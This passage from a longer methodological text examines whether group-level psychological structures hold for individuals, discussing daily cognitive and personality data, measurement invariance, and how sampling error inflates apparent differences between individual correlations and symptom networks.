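Florian Schmiedek and colleagues carried out the most demanding test on cognitive tasks in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They used nine tasks, three each for perceptual speed, working memory and episodic memory (memory for particular items or events). Across people, scores on such tasks all correlate positively, which psychologists summarize as a general factor of intelligence, or g. For each participant, they calculated how the nine scores varied together over the daily practice sessions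 and compared this pattern with the correlations across people in separate tests before and after those sessions.

They measured the difference between two patterns by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical patterns and grows with the information lost when one stands in for the other. Chance alone would have produced an average of about 0.85. The actual average was 5.90, and every participant's confidence interval lay above 0.85. For scale, the researchers deliberately distorted the between-person pattern in two ways. Treating the three abilities as unrelated produced a divergence of 0.80, and treating them as a single ability produced 11.36. The participants' average was about halfway between these two values.

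This study also shows what one of the four repairs achieves in real data. Practice improved people's scores, so the researchers removed each person's longer-term trend. The within-person patterns then became much more alike, and the average divergence between them fell from 6.84 to 3.01. But their distance from the between-person pattern barely changed, from 5.90 to 5.67, and the within-person and between-person patterns no longer overlapped at all. The general factor also almost vanished from the within-person patterns. On an index of how evenly all nine tasks rise and fall together, which has a maximum of 3, the between-person pattern scored 2.93, while the within-person patterns averaged 2.08 before the trends were removed and 1.06 afterwards.

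The researchers also tested how well the between-person pattern predicted individual scores. They used about 90,000 models to predict each person's score on one task on one day from that person's other eight scores that day. Equations from the person's own pattern worked best. After the researchers removed trends, equations from the between-person pattern predicted almost every task no better than the person's own average did, and sometimes worse.

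The study is not a full test of conditional equivalence, because Schmiedek and colleagues controlled only for trends, leaving the effects of mood, effort and changing strategies in the data. They also adjusted the speed of the daily tasks to each person, which reduced the differences between people, so they had to take the between-person pattern from other sessions. They accept that the within-person and between-person levels might correspond once a model includes every factor that affects them differently, but add that many of these factors are "probably unknown or unobservable."

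### Searching for causes nobody has named

When researchers don't know the sources of difference, they can search for the parts of the data where the between-person and within-person levels already agree. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* describes its method for doing this as the exploratory counterpart of conditional equivalence. After putting the two levels on a common scale, the method finds weighted combinations of variables and calculates how much of each combination's variance lies between people and how much within them. The difference between the two shares ranges from −1 (only within people) to +1 (only between people), and values near 0 indicate agreement.

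Suppose typing speed and accuracy correlate at 0.5 across people and at −0.5 within each person, and all variances are 1. For the sum of speed and accuracy, 75% of the variance is between people and 25% is within them, giving a value of +0.5. For speed minus accuracy, the shares are reversed and the value is −0.5. Neither value is close to 0, so the between-person and within-person levels have nothing in common here.

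Applied to the nine COGITO tasks with their trends removed, the method produced two combinations of tasks that mainly reflected differences between people, four that mainly reflected variation within people, and three on which the two levels roughly agreed. General ability had the highest value, 0.31. A contrast between a numerical and a verbal speed task had the lowest, −0.54, because participants tended to do worse at the verbal task on days when they did better at the numerical one. Overall, the data resembled an artificial mixture in which half of the within-person pattern was copied from the between-person pattern.

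This seems more encouraging than the prediction test's result, but it concerns the average participant. The average within-person pattern can overlap with the group's even when almost no individual's pattern does. The values are also relative, so a combination on which the levels agree might explain very little of anyone's performance.

### The cost of control

Conditional equivalence requires that researchers know the sources of difference and measure them well. The invented typists from the first section show what happens when they only partly succeed. The survey's covariance of −13 came from a stable part of −16 and a daily part of +3. Controlling for a perfect measure of typing ability would remove the whole stable part and leave a correlation of +0.6, which is correct for every typist. Suppose instead that a typing test captures half of the stable differences. The stable part is then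 −8, so the survey's covariance is −5 and its correlation is about −0.33. The researcher has controlled for the right cause, but the correlation still has the wrong sign, and the researcher could not tell this from the survey.

The opposite danger is controlling for too much. Voelkle and colleagues give the example of genes. Everyone except identical twins has different genes, so a researcher who controlled for a person's whole genetic makeup would "explain" all the differences between people and have nothing left to compare. Controlling for ordinary characteristics creates the same problem more gradually. Ten yes-or-no questions divide a sample into 1,024 possible subgroups, so in a study of 1,000 people, most participants would share a subgroup with few others or none. Each person would then need a separate model, and there would be no general finding.

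*The Role of Time in the Quest for Understanding Psychological Mechanisms* (Voelkle, Gische and colleagues, 2018) describes a clinician who faces this problem. She has measured serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and social anxiety in 50 patients on up to about 40 occasions each. Trials show that drugs which raise serotonin generally reduce social anxiety, but some of her patients report the opposite. If she fits one model to everyone, she ignores those patients, but if she fits a separate model to each patient, she learns nothing that applies to the next one.

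Voelkle and colleagues (2014) also mention the tempting shortcut of removing unusual people and days one by one until the rest agree. This would raise the share of matches in almost any dataset, but unless the researcher can say in advance who will be unusual, the result applies only to the people who were left in.

The objection is serious, but it applies much more to some controls than to others. A researcher can learn a new person's sex or diagnosis, or check the weather, without following that person for months. If the levels agree after controlling for a few such characteristics, the finding extends to new people who share them, as with the loadings for anxiety in men without Parkinson's disease on cool days. But estimating carry-over, such as how long a particular person's bad moods last, requires measuring that person repeatedly. Voelkle and colleagues recommend choosing controls from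 theory, such as a few genes known to produce stable differences. This keeps the number of controls small, but it limits the method to subjects psychologists already know a good deal about.

The finding on mood suggests another defense. If well-being and stress predict how far a person's structure departs from the group's, a short questionnaire might identify the people for whom the group structure is a reasonable guide. This would be more useful to a clinician than knowing that half of all comparisons match, because the clinician needs to know whether the group structure fits a particular patient. Testing the questionnaire's accuracy would require a new sample.

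Even a match between the two levels does not prove that the model contains the right causes. Voelkle and colleagues point out that different causes at each level could produce the same structure by coincidence, and controlling for one of them would then make the levels look less alike.

### Why one survey is not enough

A researcher with only a one-time survey cannot show that a group-level result holds for individuals, even after controlling for background characteristics. The researcher could find evidence that rules this out, such as men's answers varying much more than women's, which would mean that the same model does not hold for everyone.

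Like the typing survey, a one-time personality survey yields only a total. A correlation of 0.3 between warmth and calmness could come entirely from daily variation, if everyone has the same long-run averages, or entirely from lasting differences between people, if each person's levels never change. Asking about age, sex and health does not help, because either explanation could still be true within every subgroup, however small.

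Asking the same people again a week later would begin to separate the two explanations. If the correlation came from daily variation, the new answers would be unrelated to the old ones, provided moods do not carry over that long. If it came from lasting differences, the answers would be the same apart from random error. Adding a long series from just one person helps less, because it allows a test for that person but, as *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* points out, cannot show whether other people's series would look alike. According to Hamaker and Schuurman, checking homogeneity requires repeated measurements of at least two people, but a match between two does not imply a match with anyone else, so a thorough check may need a large sample. Ergodicity in its strictest form cannot be tested, because a researcher would have to observe the same person at the same moment more than once.

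How much data a study needs depends on its aim. In the simulations in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, the precision of the estimated agreement depended mostly on the number of people, and 25 occasions per person were nearly as good as many more. A study of several hundred people over a month could therefore establish how closely the group's structure matches that of the average member. To find this out for each member, researchers need a long series from every person, as in COGITO, where 100 sessions took the average participant 197 days.

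## Equal measurement without equal dynamics

Once researchers have controlled for the known sources of difference, conditional equivalence requires everything the two levels share to match, including how much a person's anxiety varies. Measurement invariance is a weaker condition that concerns only the questionnaire. The items must relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every person and on every occasion, but the trait itself may behave differently from person to person.

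Personality traits raise a separate measurement problem because researchers derived them from correlations across people. Godman and Bellander, in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, compare traits with something anyone can count, such as compliments. People who attend more social events might give more compliments than others, even though each of them gives fewer in weeks when they attend more. That would be surprising, but it would not make the meaning of "compliment" unclear. But if the questionnaire items for extraversion go together differently within one person, it is unclear whether "extraversion" means the same thing for that person.

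Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, use a definition by the psychometrician Mellenbergh. Let Y be a person's answers, Z their level on the trait and X some other characteristic. The items are invariant with respect to X if

f(Y | Z = z) = f(Y | Z = z, X = x),

where f is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, once we know someone's level on the trait, knowing X as well does not help us predict their answers.

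Suppose two people are equally agreeable, but one cares more about making a good impression and so rates herself higher on "helpful". The item is then biased, and a difference between two people's scores could reflect either agreeableness or the wish to look good. The same can happen within one person, if a bad mood makes a man rate himself as less warm on days when he is as warm as ever. Bias can also be defined with respect to the person or the day itself, and an item without such bias is invariant across persons and occasions.

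### A model in two parts

Adolf and colleagues separate the trait from its measurement with two equations. The process equation describes how a person's trait changes from one occasion to the next:

trait today = baseline + carry-over × trait yesterday + new disturbance

η(i,t) = α(i,t) + B(i,t) × η(i,t−1) + ζ(i,t)

The measurement equation links the trait to the answers:

answer = item intercept + factor loading × trait today + random error

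y(i,t) = τ(i,t) + Λ(i,t) × η(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here i is the person and t is the occasion. With several traits, B also includes the effect of one trait's level yesterday on another's level today.

Someone with a baseline of 0.6 and a carry-over of 0.4 fluctuates around a level of 0.6 / (1 − 0.4) = 1. If the item "sociable" has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.8, this person's typical answer is 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

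Adolf and colleagues start with a model in which every parameter, and the number of traits, may differ for each person on each occasion, and then add constraints. Their taxonomy has three main cases: nothing is equal, only the measurement equation is equal for everyone at all times, or both equations are. The table also includes the intermediate steps that researchers use to test for invariance, with each row adding constraints to the one above.

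| Equal across persons and occasions | Comparisons that become legitimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Which items belong to which trait | Whether people have the same broad traits, without any numbers |
| Factor loadings | How much traits vary, and how they move together |
| Item intercepts | Levels of a trait, such as whether one person is more agreeable than another or than last month |
| Error variances (full measurement invariance) | Systematic differences in the answers, all of which now reflect the traits |
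| The process equation, with carry-over that dies out (ergodicity) | Any mean, spread or correlation from the group, applied to any person |

If no measurement parameters are equal, a pooled analysis describes a mixture of people and days, and a two-point gap between two people's answers has no clear meaning. Under full measurement invariance, the gap reflects a difference in their traits. Pooled results about the items then apply to every person, but pooled results about how the traits behave over time still describe a mixture. Adolf and colleagues therefore treat measurement equivalence as a kind of agreement between the group and individual levels that is distinct from ergodicity.

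### The same traits, related differently

Suppose measurement invariance holds, and Anna's extraversion and agreeableness correlate at 0.5 from day to day while Ben's correlate at −0.5. If every item has a loading of 0.8 and a total variance of 1 in both people, an extraversion item and an agreeableness item correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 in Anna and at −0.32 in Ben. Because the traits mean the same in both people, a researcher can say that Anna and Ben differ in how their traits correlate, but no single group correlation describes them both.

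*Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter* (Borsboom and Dolan, 2007) uses height and weight to show that such differences need not cast doubt on the measurement. Adults shrink a little as they age, so height and weight correlate positively over time in a person who steadily loses weight, negatively in one who steadily gains it, and not at all in one whose weight only fluctuates. A tape measure still measures height in all three. Borsboom and Dolan also report that alcohol makes one of them more sociable and the other less so.

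Borsboom and Dolan were replying to Nesselroade and colleagues, whose "idiographic filter" is nearly the reverse of measurement invariance. It lets each person have different loadings but requires the correlations among the factors to be the same in everyone. The idea has some appeal because people can express the same trait through different behavior. To compare two people's athletic performance, a researcher might have to ask one about tennis and the other about golf. Borsboom and Dolan object that equal correlations are not evidence that two people have the same trait, and may even be evidence against it if theory predicts opposite correlations, as with the two drinkers. Without equal loadings, researchers would have to rely on their judgment that two people's factors look alike.

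The tennis and golf case shows that invariance can fail for more than one reason. The trait may be missing or different in some people, or the questionnaire may suit them badly. But either is a problem for anyone scoring a standard personality questionnaire, because everyone has answered the same items.

When invariance holds, researchers can compare changes within a person with differences between people. Borsboom and Dolan imagine that Hank's score rises by 10 points and that he also scores 10 points higher than Jane. To treat the two gaps as equal amounts of the same thing, a researcher needs equal loadings, intercepts and error variances across both people and occasions. Stationarity is not required, because the items could measure Hank's agreeableness in the same way even if it changed over time without settling around an average.

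However, the researcher must keep people's averages and trends in the model. Subtracting each person's average, as Voelkle and colleagues did with the attentiveness ratings, removes the difference between Hank and Jane that the researcher wants to interpret.

### Three students over 90 days

Adolf and colleagues applied these tests to data that Borkenau and Ostendorf published in 1998. On 90 successive days, 22 students rated how well 30 adjectives described them that day, on a seven-point scale. In surveys of many people, these adjectives measure the Big Five. Adolf and colleagues reanalyzed only three students, chosen because their answers were roughly normally distributed and showed no obvious trends. They used six adjectives for extraversion (such as "lively" and "shy") and six for agreeableness (such as "considerate" and "selfish").

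The process equation differed between students, even in a sample selected for well-behaved data. In student 7, agreeableness carried over from one day to the next, but extraversion did not. Student 13 had no carry-over in either trait. In student 22, each trait depended on the levels of both traits over the previous two days.

To test the measurement equation, the researchers compared the students in pairs, adding one kind of equality at a time. They judged each model mainly by two indices of fit. One was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rises with poorer fit and with each additional parameter, so lower values are better.

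| Students | Same pattern of items | Equal loadings added | Equal intercepts added | Equal error variances added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 13 | 2,942 | 2,913 | 3,044 | 3,056 |
| 7 and 22 | 2,616 | 2,583 | 2,757 | 2,745 |
| 13 and 22 | 3,053 | 3,025 | 3,066 | 6,387 |

In all three pairs, the model with equal loadings fit best, and adding equal intercepts worsened the fit. (The value of 6,387 is so far from the others that the estimation may have failed, but equality had already broken down one step earlier.) By the standards of the taxonomy, researchers may compare how these students' traits vary and correlate, but not how extraverted or agreeable the students are. This is awkward for ordinary personality testing, whose main purpose is to compare people's levels.

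The support for equal loadings is also modest. The BIC favors simpler models, so with 90 days per student it can miss real differences. The researchers assumed without testing that the two-trait pattern held for each student, although the person-by-person analyses described earlier found that the number and content of factors often differ. Some agreeableness items hardly reflected the trait. The loading for "helpful" was close to zero, and the researchers doubted whether student 7's answers reflected a single trait of agreeableness. They caution that equal loadings within each student do not show that the same traits account for the differences between students.

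Their test of invariance over time covered only student 7. They added the student's daily rating for "bad-tempered" and checked whether it affected the other answers directly, beyond any effect on the two traits. A model with direct effects on all 12 items fitted significantly better (p = 0.001), which suggests that bad temper biased at least one of them. But the BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, favored the model without these effects. Even clear evidence that mood caused no bias would not have ruled out bias from other sources, such as tiredness or boredom with the questionnaire.

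### Differences that a one-time survey hides

Most research on the Big Five relies on surveys rather than daily ratings, and ordinary factor analysis of a survey assumes that everyone has the same loadings. Molenaar and his collaborators showed that this assumption can be wrong even when the model fits well.

The simulated people in the first section each had their own factor structure, although a single-factor model fitted the differences between them. *The relationship between the structure of interindividual and intraindividual variability* (Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade, 2003) reports the same problem in the factor models that behavior geneticists use, where the results could be entirely unrelated to the structure within any of the simulated people.

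*How to improve the regression factor score predictor* (Beauducel, Hilger and Weide, 2025) summarizes a mathematical explanation that Kelderman and Molenaar gave in 2007. If loadings are normally distributed across people and independent of one another, the covariances between items are exactly the same as in a population where everyone has the same loadings.

The case of a single trait shows why. Let the trait η have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person's loading on item j is λj + dj, where λj is the average loading and dj is that person's departure from it. The departures average zero and are unrelated to the trait and to one another. Apart from random error, which averages out, the covariance between items j and k is the average over people of

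(λj + dj) × (λk + dk) × η².

Every term that contains a departure averages to zero, leaving λj × λk, the same covariance as when everyone has the same loadings. The departures increase the variance of each item, but an ordinary analysis treats this extra variance as random error.

Suppose loadings vary across people with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true error variance is 0.26. Each item has a variance of 0.49 + 0.25 + 0.26 = 1, and any two items have a covariance of 0.49. An ordinary factor analysis would fit perfectly, with a loading of 0.7 and an error variance of 0.51. Yet about 8% of the individual loadings are negative, so those people rate themselves lower on "sympathetic" the more agreeable they are. A bigger sample would not reveal this, because the model matches the covariances of the whole population exactly. Kelderman and Molenaar also found that the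 usual test of fit has little power to detect differences in loadings between people.

The good fit of the five-factor model in surveys is therefore no evidence either way about whether the questionnaire works the same in everyone. The simulations show that a survey could miss differences between people in how it works, but not whether real people differ in this way.

### What defenders can answer

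One reply is that survey answers contain more information than their covariances. When loadings differ between people, answers vary more among people far from the trait's average, so very high and very low answers are more common than in a normal distribution. Kelderman and Molenaar recommend checking for this. But answers on a rating scale can depart from a normal distribution for many other reasons.

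Beauducel and colleagues propose a more specific test. They repeat the factor analysis once for each person, leaving that person out, and record how much each loading varies across these analyses. They then do the same with simulated samples in which everybody has the same loadings. For a factor with ten items, they conclude that loadings differ between people if the loadings of at least seven items vary more than in the simulations. In Big Five data, scores that allowed for individual loadings appeared to measure emotional stability better than conventional scores did. The test is lenient, since it would still find differences about 17% of the time if everybody had the same loadings. Unusual answers that have nothing to do with loadings may also affect the result, because leaving out a person with extreme answers changes the analysis more.

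Another reply is that hidden differences may have little effect on the accuracy of total scores. In the example above, the average of 12 such items would correlate at 0.96 with the true trait, compared with 0.98 if everyone had a loading of 0.7 and the same error variance of 0.26. With only three items, the figures are 0.86 and 0.92. A long questionnaire could therefore rank people well even though individual items work differently in different people. But this depends on the departures being independent, so that they partly cancel. If some people express a trait strongly in all their answers, the departures add up, and the total score mixes the trait with expressiveness. Beauducel and colleagues also note that trait scores were considerably less accurate in Molenaar's simulations.

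The best reply is to measure people repeatedly, because differences in loadings then become visible. If someone has loadings of 0.7 and −0.2 on two items, their answers to those items will covary negatively from day to day, while the group's model predicts a positive covariance. The objection therefore rules out using a one-time survey to establish invariance, but not invariance itself, which researchers can test by measuring each person on enough occasions.

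Invariance may well fail such a test. *Improving the comparability of momentary affect assessments* (Koch, Jähne and colleagues, 2026) argues that feelings combine differently in different people. Daily hassles may make one person stressed and angry, while trouble at work makes another stressed and anxious but not angry. A single score for negative mood then means something different for each of them. Yet 71.8% of the studies in a review of research on momentary feelings used such a score. The argument concerns passing feelings, so it may not hold for personality items.

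Other studies compare the average structure within people with the structure between them. *Examining the Dynamic Structure of Daily Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior*, which used 9,041 daily reports from 101 people, found two factors between people but four within them. *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis* found that the two structures of self-compassion were broadly similar but not identical. Adolf and colleagues accept that even their weaker condition may be too strict for real data.

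If a test of equal measurement fails because a few items are biased, researchers can still compare people on the others. They can also look for whatever explains the bias, as in conditional equivalence. When the measurement changes within a person, a method by Vogelsmeier, Vermunt and colleagues can help find out when. It sorts each person's occasions into a few states, each with its own measurement model, so researchers need not guess in advance what will change. Molenaar (2016), in *Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Methodology*, argues that a factor can keep its meaning even while its loadings change, provided that a suitable mathematical transformation reveals something constant underneath. He was answering Sterba and Bauer's objection that such a factor would mean something different on each occasion, and he acknowledged that his answer still had to be shown to work on real data.

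Repeated measurements are most limited for lasting traits. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) pointed out that if someone's conscientiousness hardly changes, their answers will vary from day to day mostly because of random error, leaving no factor structure to find. Daily data can show whether items measure passing states in the same way in everyone, but testing this for the lasting trait would require people whose trait changes substantially. Such a test is easy for height, because a man who puts on platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Borsboom and colleagues argue that nobody has shown the equivalent for psychological traits such as intelligence.

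## How sampling error exaggerates differences between people

Repeated measurements of a person give only an estimate of how that person's states vary together. If someone rates their calmness and warmth on 50 days, the two ratings will have some correlation, but another 50 days would have given a slightly different figure. The difference between the estimate and the person's true correlation is sampling error. Researchers who compare individuals have to allow for it, because it makes people look more different than they are.

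Suppose that 100 people all have the same true within-person correlation of 0.3. The Personality Project, a website on personality research, gives a formula for the standard error of a correlation, which is the typical size of its sampling error:

standard error = (1 − r²) / √(N − 2)

Here r is the correlation and N is the number of observations. With 50 days per person, the standard error is 0.91 / √48, or about 0.13, so about 95 of the 100 estimates would fall between 0.04 and 0.56. A researcher could easily conclude that calmness and warmth are closely related in some people and barely related in others, even though the true correlation is the same for everyone.

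The spread of people's estimates is their apparent heterogeneity. True heterogeneity is the part that sampling error did not produce:

variance of estimates = variance of true values + variance of sampling error

*On the importance of avoiding shortcuts in applying cognitive models* describes how researchers overestimate the variance between people when they treat each participant's average as that participant's true value. The overestimate is σ²/K, where σ² is the variance of a single trial and K is the number of trials per person. This error shrinks as K grows, but researchers usually don't know σ², so they can't say in advance how many trials are enough.

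Defenders of group data can use this point without assuming ergodicity. If some of the differences that critics report are due to chance, the group's value fits individuals better than their separate estimates suggest. The argument is stronger when chance accounts for more of the differences.

### Nine correlations in six samples

In the 2018 study that Adolf and Fried answered in their letter, Fisher and colleagues reanalyzed six existing datasets and reported how widely individuals' correlations were spread. Sample 1 had 78 people, 43 with an anxiety disorder or depression and 35 healthy, who rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. Sample 2 had heart recordings from 69 people, some with panic disorder or post-traumatic stress. Sample 3 had 83 people with personality disorders, who answered once a day for up to 100 days. Samples 4 and 5 came from trials of treatments for depression,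 in which 63 and 64 people answered up to ten times a day for six days before treatment began. Sample 6 had 535 members of the Dutch public, who answered up to three times a day for 30 days.

The researchers calculated each correlation in two ways. Individual correlations used one person's whole series of observations. Group correlations used cross-sections, which imitate one-time surveys. One cross-section contained everyone's first observation, another contained everyone's second, and so on. (In samples 1 and 2, they picked the rows at random.) Each observation therefore counted once in a person's series and once in a cross-section. Sample 1 yielded 78 individual correlations and 78 group correlations for each pair of variables.

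The table gives the average of each set of correlations, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Sample and pair of variables | Individuals | Cross-sections |
|---|---|---|
| 1: depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| 1: depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| 1: fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| 2: heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
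| 3: positive and negative mood | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| 4: positive and negative mood | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| 5: positive and negative mood | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| 6: positive and negative mood, low arousal | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| 6: positive and negative mood, high arousal | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

Fisher and colleagues count the averages as agreeing in four of the nine comparisons. All four are between positive and negative mood, and the averages differed by at most 0.08. They count heart rate as a disagreement because the difference grew from 0.04 to 0.21 once they removed carry-over from one moment to the next.

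The largest gaps are in sample 1, probably because it mixes patients with healthy people. Patients tend to score higher on both depressed mood and loss of pleasure, which adds large, lasting differences between people. By Hamaker's weighted sum, a within-person correlation of 0.47 can yield a one-time correlation of 0.75 only if at least 53% of the variance in each variable is between people, assuming that share is the same for both. A sample of patients alone might well have given a group figure closer to the individual one.

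In all nine comparisons, the standard deviation was larger across individuals than across cross-sections, by a factor of 2.09 to 4 (2.84 on average). The abstract reports a variance two to four times larger, but these ratios compare standard deviations, so the variances differ by a factor of roughly 4 to 16.

### What the group spread measures

The two columns describe different things, so comparing them does not measure how much group data leave out about individual members. Each cross-section's correlation summarizes 78 people. The spread of 78 such correlations shows how much that summary changes when the same people answer at another moment, not how much the people differ from one another.

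In the study's sample 1, depressed mood, rated from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 22.01 at the individual level and 2.77 at the group level. If 2.77 measured how much people differ, about two thirds of a sample that mixes depressed patients and healthy volunteers would score within three points of the average, which is not credible. The total variance in a survey would also be smaller than the within-person variance, which is impossible because the total includes the within-person part.

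The group standard deviation of 2.77 is consistent with the spread of averages. The average of 78 people has a standard deviation smaller than a single person's by a factor of about √78, or 8.8, and 2.77 × 8.8 is 24.5, close to the individual standard deviation of 22.01. In sample 3, multiplying the group standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.07 by √83 gives 0.73 and 0.64, and the individual ones were 0.74 and 0.64. Across all 15 variables, the individual standard deviation was on average 7.85 times the group one. Averaging over groups of these sizes would by itself produce ratios between about 7.6 and 9.1.

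The group spreads of the correlations are also about the size of a standard error. For 83 people and a correlation near zero, the formula gives a standard error of 0.11, and the group spread in sample 3 is 0.09. For 58 people and a correlation of −0.66, it gives 0.08, and the group spread in sample 6 is 0.07. The ratio of the individual spread to the group spread therefore depends on how many people are in each cross-section. With 7,800 people instead of 78, the group spread for depressed mood and loss of pleasure would fall from 0.07 to about 0.007, and the ratio would rise from about 3 to about 33, without any change in the individuals.

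Fisher and colleagues calculate that a range that should hold 99.7% of individual correlations, going by the group data, holds only 68%. The range extends three group standard deviations on either side of the average, which is about one individual standard deviation. But the group standard deviation is a standard error, which predicts where the next group's correlation will fall, and using it to predict individual correlations would be a misreading. After Hamaker and the statistician Oisín Ryan challenged the study, Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia published *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan* (2019). Its title refers to "temporal instability" within a sample, which is a fair name for what the group standard deviations measure.

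The comparison is still useful as a rough test of whether individuals differ at all. If everyone had the same means and the same correlations, a series of 78 occasions and a cross-section of 78 people would be equally noisy, so the two spreads would match. In the data, the individual spread is always at least twice as large as the cross-sectional spread.

### How much of the spread is chance

Fisher and colleagues do not estimate how much of the spread between individuals comes from sampling error, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The within-person correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.47, with about 130 observations per person. The standard error is therefore 0.78 / √128, or about 0.07, compared with an observed standard deviation of 0.23. The corresponding variances are 0.0047 and 0.053, so sampling error accounts for about 9% of the observed variance.

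That is too optimistic if moods carry over from one survey to the next. If carry-over cut the effective number of observations to a third, the standard error would be about 0.12 and chance would account for about 28% of the variance. By a standard approximation, a reduction that large would take a carry-over of about 0.7 in both variables.

As a better check, the researchers repeated the analysis with carry-over removed. They predicted each observation from the same person's previous value on each variable, adding earlier values where necessary, and kept only the part they could not predict. These remainders are nearly unrelated over time, so each one counts as a full observation. The standard deviation across individuals fell only from 0.23 to 0.22, and the share due to chance, by the formula, is now about 11%. The same calculation gives about 6% for heart rate, with 925 observations per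 person, and 21% to 25% for mood in samples 3 and 6, where the series averaged 94 and 68 observations.

Sampling error therefore exaggerates the differences in these samples but does not create them. After subtracting it, people's true correlations between depressed mood and loss of pleasure still have a standard deviation of about 0.20 to 0.22. The variation matters more for fear and avoidance, because their average correlation was only 0.23. The observed standard deviation, also 0.23, implies that about one person in six has a negative correlation, meaning that they avoid less when they are more afraid. Subtracting sampling error reduces this to about one in seven, or one in ten under the pessimistic assumption about carry-over. These people matter to therapists because the usual treatment for phobias, in which patients face what they fear, is based on a link between fear and avoidance.

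The remaining spread may not be entirely psychological either. A healthy volunteer who is almost never afraid will rate fear near zero in every survey, so that person's correlation will be close to zero even if they would avoid a situation that did frighten them. Subtracting sampling error might not remove this difference, because it removes only what a longer study would remove, and a longer study of this volunteer might also find a correlation near zero.

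### Identical people with different networks

The calculation concerns one correlation at a time, but many studies of individuals estimate dozens of relations at once, and sampling error distorts those results far more. Researchers on mental disorders, for example, often describe a patient's symptoms as a network, in which a link joins two symptoms that rise and fall together after controlling for all the others. They estimate one network per patient, compare the networks, and report that no two patients are alike.

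Hoekstra, Epskamp and Borsboom (2023), in *Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis*, ask how much the estimated symptom networks of identical patients would differ. Suppose every patient has five symptoms and all ten possible links between them exist. Earlier simulations suggest that with 50 observations per patient, a study would detect each link about half the time. Each estimated network would then contain about five of the ten links, chosen by chance. The probability that a given link appears in both of two patients' networks is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the two networks share on average 25% of the possible links. They are identical only if they agree on all ten links. The probability of agreement on each link is 0.5, so this happens about once in 1,024 comparisons, or less than 0.1% of the time.

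In one set of three networks that Hoekstra and colleagues drew in this way, the pairs shared 20%, 10% and 40% of the possible links. Someone looking at these networks would think the patients needed different treatments. Counting links that are missing from both networks as agreement raises the expected figure only to 50%. Better data help a good deal, but even if a study detected 90% of the links, two identical patients would share about 80% of them, and their estimated networks would differ 86% of the time.

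Part of the exaggeration comes from classifying each link as present or absent. If a method keeps only links above 0.15, a patient with an estimate of 0.16 has the link and a patient with 0.14 doesn't, even though the two estimates are practically the same and may differ only by chance.

Real links vary in strength, and some networks have many more than others, so Hoekstra and colleagues also simulated data from three networks: an artificial chain of eight variables with strong links, a network based on one patient's mood ratings, and the average network of 129 patients. In each run, every simulated person followed the same network, so any differences between people's estimated networks were due to chance. The researchers varied the number of people (50, 100 or 200) and occasions per person (50, 100, 200 or 400), ran each combination 100 times, and compared three common estimation methods.

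The graphicalVAR method estimates each person's network separately and sets weak links to zero. For three people drawn from the simulation with the artificial chain and 50 occasions, the estimated networks contained 36%, 14% and 46% of the possible links between variables at the same moment, and 44%, 0% and 32% of the possible links from one occasion to the next. With 400 occasions, all three networks contained every true same-moment link, but the share of possible links from one occasion to the next still ranged from 37% to 63%.

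Some researchers instead compare the importance of each symptom, measured by the total strength of its links, because the most connected symptom seems a natural target for treatment. This worked no better. With few occasions, the importance scores of two identical people could correlate negatively. For the average network of 129 patients, the correlation between two people's scores for outgoing links had a median of almost zero and remained low even with 400 occasions.

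The mlVAR method estimates everyone's network together and pulls each person's values toward the group's. It also reports how much each link varies across people, and researchers have treated a standard deviation above 1 as a sign of large individual differences. In a simulation where every person was identical, this rule raised few false alarms with 50 people and 50 occasions, and none for same-moment links with 200 people and 400 occasions. Because the simulated people did not differ, these results do not show whether mlVAR would detect real differences.

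The third method, GIMME, looks for links that improve the model for at least 75% of people, then adds further links for individuals. Hoekstra and colleagues measured similarity as the percentage of detected links that were group links, which should have been 100%. With 50 people and 50 occasions, it was 7% to 10%, so most links seemed to be personal. With 400 occasions, the median was 97% for the artificial chain but only 64% for each of the other two networks. The percentage also fell as the number of people rose, probably because each additional person brings new chance links.

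Hoekstra and colleagues conclude that comparing individual networks takes at least 200 occasions per person under ideal conditions, and possibly more than 400 when links are weak. Published studies often have about 60. The requirement is high because a network of ten variables over time involves estimating 145 numbers, 100 for effects from one occasion to the next and 45 for links at the same moment. Carry-over between occasions also reduces how much each observation adds.

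The same concern applies to personality factors, because a factor, like a link, can be missed in one person's data. The person-by-person analyses in the first section seldom found all five factors, which is among the strongest evidence against applying the Big Five to individuals. But a daily questionnaire with 30 items produces 435 correlations per person, and with 90 days of answers each has a sampling error of about 0.1. A trait on which someone hardly varied during that period could easily fail to appear as a factor. Some of the differences between people in these analyses may therefore be due to chance. Simulating people who all share one structure, and analyzing each of them separately, could show how much.

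Some reported differences are too large for sampling error alone to explain. Schmiedek and colleagues found a gap between within-person and between-person patterns of cognitive performance that was about seven times what chance would produce.

### Testing for differences

The Individual Network Invariance Test (INIT) is designed to separate true heterogeneity from chance, which looking at networks side by side cannot do. It fits two models to the data of two or more people, one with a separate network for each person and one with a single network for everyone. The model with separate networks always fits better because it is more flexible, so the test compares the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 points for every parameter a model estimates. The test reports a difference only when separate networks improve the fit by more than the extra penalty.

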